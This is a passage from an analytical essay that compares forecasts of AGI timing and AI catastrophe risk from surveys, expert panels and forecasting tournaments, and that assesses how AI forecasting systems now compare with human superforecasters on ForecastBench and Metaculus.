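| Metaculus, stronger question | Late 2026 | Harder tests, including robotics | About 1,900 users | April 2030 |
| Sentinel | 2026 | Superhuman AI | Sentinel's forecasters | About 2028 |

### What LEAP's 2050 means

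The LEAP years apply only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance and, if it does happen before 2100, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. FRI also reports conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which correspond to overall chances of 20% and 60%.

For the experts' overall chance to be 50%, their conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between their 50% estimate for 2050 and their 75% estimate for 2065, so their overall 50% date is around 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' figures give an overall chance of about 40% by 2047, so their overall 50% date is also some years later than the published one.

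These conversions are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the overall chance at 60%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional chances by 2050 are 50%, 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives chances by 2050 of 30%, 24% and about 86%, and the median of those is 30%. FRI could calculate the exact figure from the individual answers.

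With this correction, the LEAP experts' even-odds date is about 27 years later than Metaculus's. When the forecasts were made explains only a little of the gap, because in October 2025, six months before the LEAP survey, Metaculus's date was about 24 years earlier than the experts'.

LEAP's and Metaculus's definitions of AGI are harder to compare than the definitions used in 2022, because neither is stricter in every respect. LEAP's doesn't require robotics, which should make its date earlier. But it requires AI that excels in every desk job, is sold at a limited price and convinces the panel, which should make the date later. The definitions may explain several years of the gap, but hardly all of it, especially since Metaculus users also forecast much earlier dates in 2022.

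FRI's superforecasters have roughly doubled their estimate of the chance of AGI by about 2050, while its experts' estimate has hardly changed. This compares the XPT's Bostrom question with LEAP's AGI question, which are reasonably comparable because both depend on someone recognizing AGI. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave 21% by 2050 and its experts 46%. In 2026, the superforecasters' answers to LEAP imply about 40% by 2047, and the experts' answers imply about 40% by 2050. The experts' figures are weak evidence of a trend, because only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question and LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists. The superforecasters' shift is more convincing because both samples come from the same small pool.

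### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts randomly assigned its questions about tasks and occupations to respondents. In 2023, the forecast was 2047 for machines doing "every task" (HLMI) and 2116 for automating "all occupations" (full automation). If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, yet the forecast for it was 69 years later. Respondents may associate tasks with computer work, and occupations with surgeons, plumbers and priests. This change of wording moved the forecast by more than twice the gap between LEAP and Metaculus.

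Each date also depends on how it was calculated. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the survey's curves and combining them both require judgment. Survey respondents also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people adopt. LEAP's AGI has to be commercially available, so 2047 and 2050 would refer to different events even if the two definitions of AI were identical.

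The XPT's participants showed such effects even after deliberating. After the tournament, FRI asked them for the chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy as profoundly. The median superforecaster answered 13%, while a straight line between the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion, and many more people answered it than had answered the Bostrom question. But in that survey, the same 78 superforecasters gave a median of 3.8% for a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070 and 3% for such a year by 2100, though the chance can't be lower for the later deadline.

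Two of the LEAP experts' forecasts also seem inconsistent. On average, they put 35% on AI having at least the impact of agriculture by 2040, including 11% on an impact comparable to the rise of humans, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts may think AI can transform the world without meeting FRI's definition of AGI. A minority with very high estimates may also explain part of the difference, since they would raise the 35%, which is an average, more than the 20%, which comes from medians.

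FRI made a wording mistake of its own when it reported LEAP panelists' predicted shares of a future vote as probabilities. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But a vote share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that the candidate will win. One FRI researcher at first defended the probability wording, arguing that asking about a future vote makes it possible to reward accuracy. FRI then changed the wording in the report and its launch post, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

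Critics also objected to the answer choices. Even the "slow" description has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so panelists who expected less had no lower option. FRI replied that panelists were choosing the best match and that "slow" also covered any slower progress. That is a reasonable defense of the question, but it means a vote for "slow" gives little information about how much progress the panelist expected.

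The 2026 AGI question avoids the earlier mistake because forecasters estimate how likely a majority is to agree, not how large the majority will be. The 80% is therefore a probability, but it is the probability of a majority vote, which will come later than AGI itself if panelists are slow to recognize it.

### The risk of disaster by 2100

Risk estimates are harder to compare than dates, because the organizations ask about different disasters. The XPT had separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. AI Impacts asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include a future where billions of people survive but AI is in charge. In September 2022, Samotsvety estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend.

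| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% | – |
| XPT AI experts | Same | 2100 | 12% | – |
| XPT superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| XPT AI experts | Same | 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI Impacts respondents | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Same | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
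| AI Impacts respondents | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takes over, barring an earlier catastrophe | 2100 | 25% (group estimate) | – |

The XPT's AI experts gave an estimate nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times theirs for extinction. The gap is real, since both groups answered the same questions at the same time.

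The superforecasters also expected advanced AI later, which explains some of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked both groups to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters then gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the experts 6%. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%. The ratio therefore falls to little more than two when both groups assume AGI by 2070 and forecast to 2200. These answers were quick and used a less precise definition of extinction, but they suggest that much of the dispute is about timing rather than whether extinction will happen.

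The rest may have something to do with who the experts were. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This doesn't settle who is right. People who worry about AI are more likely to go to such meetups, and the meetups may also make people worry.

The XPT's AI experts and the AI Impacts respondents may not disagree. The AI Impacts outcome is broader than extinction, so its median of 5% should be higher than the XPT experts' 3%. The gap within the AI Impacts survey is larger. Its mean is 16.2%, well above its median, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. A newspaper could accurately report either the median or the mean as what AI researchers think.

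Wording affects these estimates too. The median was 5% for extinction from AI overall but 10% for extinction through loss of control, which can't be more likely because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism seems to make the danger easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline left the median at 5%, which suggests that respondents either expected any disaster within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

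Samotsvety's 25% is for an AI takeover, which need not kill anyone, while the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% is for human extinction. One of the main arguments against extinction in the XPT was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them all down. This argument doesn't rule out a takeover. Samotsvety also expected AGI sooner and left out futures in which some other catastrophe came first. The two groups surely still disagree about the risk, but these two numbers don't show by how much.

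The estimates around 5% are also less independent than they look. FRI's briefing for the XPT's AI risk questions listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. Participants had read those numbers before giving their own, and some may have hesitated to give very different ones.

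## Whose forecasts have proved more accurate?

Superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate on short-run questions overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters usually by more. The most accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks have come from people who follow the field closely, most of whom expected fast progress.

### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

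Both groups far outscored a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants generally failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

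AI did not change slowly. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

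For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is about 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The experts thought the outcome nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, though the two scores are similar. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But faster progress in language models makes all four more likely, so they are far from independent, and the evidence in the experts' favor is closer to one surprise than to four.

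The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists are optimistic about their own technology. On climate technology, the same optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

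FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on human extinction deserve more trust, but participants with better scores were neither more nor less worried about the long-run risks than the rest. More questions resolve in 2030, including the Bostrom question on AGI, to which the experts gave a probability of 9% and the superforecasters 1%.

### LEAP's early forecasts

Some of the forecasts that LEAP panelists made in 2025 already look too low. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts forecast 90% or more. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, is a LEAP panelist. FRI's 90%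 threshold refers to Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, which exclude the hardest problems. The 94% probably covers the same tiers, because Todd compares it directly with his own LEAP forecast.

A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so one low forecast is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. But models passed the 2030 figure more than three years early, which is a large error for a forecast made in 2025.

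The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert answered 60%, while a quarter of the experts answered above 81% and a quarter below 30%. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

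If the solution holds up, the 60% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027 and would score 0.86, even though he expected faster progress than most of the panel on other questions. When the deadline is distant, forecasters can be badly wrong about timing and still score well.

AI Impacts' respondents would then be further off. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, and Todd reports that the median answer among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The researchers answered at least half a year before the LEAP panel, and their question may have been stricter, since LEAP counts substantial help from AI, but neither difference comes close to explaining an error of 28 years.

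LEAP's more recent forecasts have had less time to be proved wrong, but one was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long this "time horizon" would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours and judged in October that he was on track.

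In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. So superforecasters, who were very cautious about AI in 2022, are no longer always the more cautious group.

### Does it depend on who is asked?

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI worked with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest to analyze the answers of 421 people.

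| Measure | When forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
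| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was far off. The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But the fastest growth many of them considered was a tripling, which would have brought even the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion, short of the actual revenue. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a novice much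 useful help.

AI Digest's forecasters almost exactly predicted FrontierMath scores a year ahead. They were not typical of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. In the second half of 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 as part of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Most panelists' forecasts were lower, but models passed 32% before 2026 began.

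Selection probably explains part of this difference, but believing that AGI is near didn't make people more accurate within the survey. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, or slightly better. Knowing the benchmarks and how quickly models tend to improve on them may have mattered more. The one-year deadline also helped, since it left much less room for error than a five-year one.

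People who predicted very early dates have had mixed results. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey, according to the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their scenario, AI 2027, was too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

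Todd ranks the leaders of AI companies as the most accurate, though slightly too optimistic, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public last. He suggests that people would have forecast well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. His ranking is informal, and the groups often answered different questions. Todd also has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he judges many of his own forecasts to have been too slow.

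All of this evidence comes from one period of unusually rapid progress, which favors anyone who expected rapid progress, whatever their reasons. A forecaster who always expects new technology to arrive quickly would have beaten the superforecasters on AI since 2022 but lost to them on green hydrogen. Most of the cautious forecasters, and Todd, were also right to expect no large effect from AI on GDP or employment by now.

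### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, FRI's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, issues 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which FRI generates from templates and public data such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket. For these, forecasters see the market's probability as it stood ten days before their answers are due.

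Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on July 21, 2024, and AI systems have since answered different ones, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty to compare them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains the adjustment for market questions. FRI subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due from the forecaster's Brier score. Suppose the market gives an event 70%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The market scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative number means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did.

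In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute replied with its own data in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh the reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

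Finding that forecasters are "indistinguishable" doesn't show that they are equally accurate. FRI's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, meaning that if it and the human forecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The test could also give this result if either were modestly more accurate. FRI acknowledged that its adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, that new results could change the ranking, and that the data fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

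Most LEAP panelists had not expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline so soon. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster predicted it would happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that some of those superforecasters thought the milestone would mean little. One respondent noted that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

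### Good Judgment Inc.'s objections

Good Judgment Inc. published its reply, *Not So Fast*, about a week after FRI's post. *Not So Fast* made four main complaints: FRI was comparing new AI systems with a two-year-old snapshot, the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and barely updated their answers, many questions were unlike those that real clients ask, and AI systems might be copying the market.

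The age of the baseline is a serious problem, as FRI agrees, and the small sample makes it worse. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. Dominus puts the superforecasters' adjusted score at −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016) and Cassi's at −0.0220. The gap is much smaller than the uncertainty about either score.

Teamwork and updating also matter because both helped superforecasters earn their reputation. FRI's comparison is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of Good Judgment Inc.'s full service. It is better evidence about the accuracy of a panel like LEAP, whose superforecasters also answer alone.

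Good Judgment Inc. objects that some "market questions" are really about data. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which leaves little scope for political judgment. The objection weakens FRI's argument that market questions are the better test of humanlike forecasting skill, but it doesn't affect the result on the questions FRI asked.

The complaint about copying market prices applies much better to most AI systems than to Cassi's. FRI had found that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it saw. Dominus calculated how copying would score on the benchmark's published scale, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price in the prompt would score 70.9, and submitting the newer price from the due date would score 72.3. FRI's baseline models scored only 68.1 with the price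 and 51.5 without it. But Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying alone can't explain either score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some cited them in their rationales.

It's less certain that Cassi's system can beat the market. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both do significantly better. Dominus argues that these two don't need it because other people had named them beforehand. That isn't a good reason for Cassi's system, because FRI named it for already doing well on the same leaderboard, so the choice was not independent of the data.

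Good Judgment Inc. also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The company says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. For example, it says they kept their forecast of a September 2025 cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but at 92% the market's Brier score would have been only 0.0064, so a single decision is very weak evidence of skill.

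Both organizations have an interest in the outcome. Good Judgment Inc. sells superforecasters' work. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the company owns the "Superforecaster" trademark and is building its own AI forecasting tools. FRI doesn't sell forecasts in the same way, but a striking result draws attention to its benchmark.

### Humans and bots on the same questions

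Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten experienced "Pro Forecasters" competes with the ten best bots that developers enter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros won by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the lead is no evidence that they were better.

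The Pros' lead over the bots fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus's 95% interval for the spring result ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. In July, Good Judgment Inc. quoted Metaculus as saying that the Pros led every season "by a large margin". The spring result had already made that description out of date, though Metaculus did not publish its spring analysis until September.

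In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Which bots were on a team also mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the Pros by about 12 points.

Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. An AI system from the company Preseen finished third in spring 2026, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup by late August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not match the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

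Metaculus's results support FRI's because they involve different people, newer questions and another scoring method. The two sets of results are not fully independent, though, because ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Metaculus and a Cassi bot was also fourth in the summer cup in August.

FRI planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment Inc. warned that repeating the old design would only restart the clock. Hatch wants superforecasters and AI systems to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring rules, and says no frontier lab has accepted his invitation. FutureEval comes close to that design, but Hatch doesn't regard Metaculus's Pros as a substitute for Good Judgment Inc.'s superforecasters.
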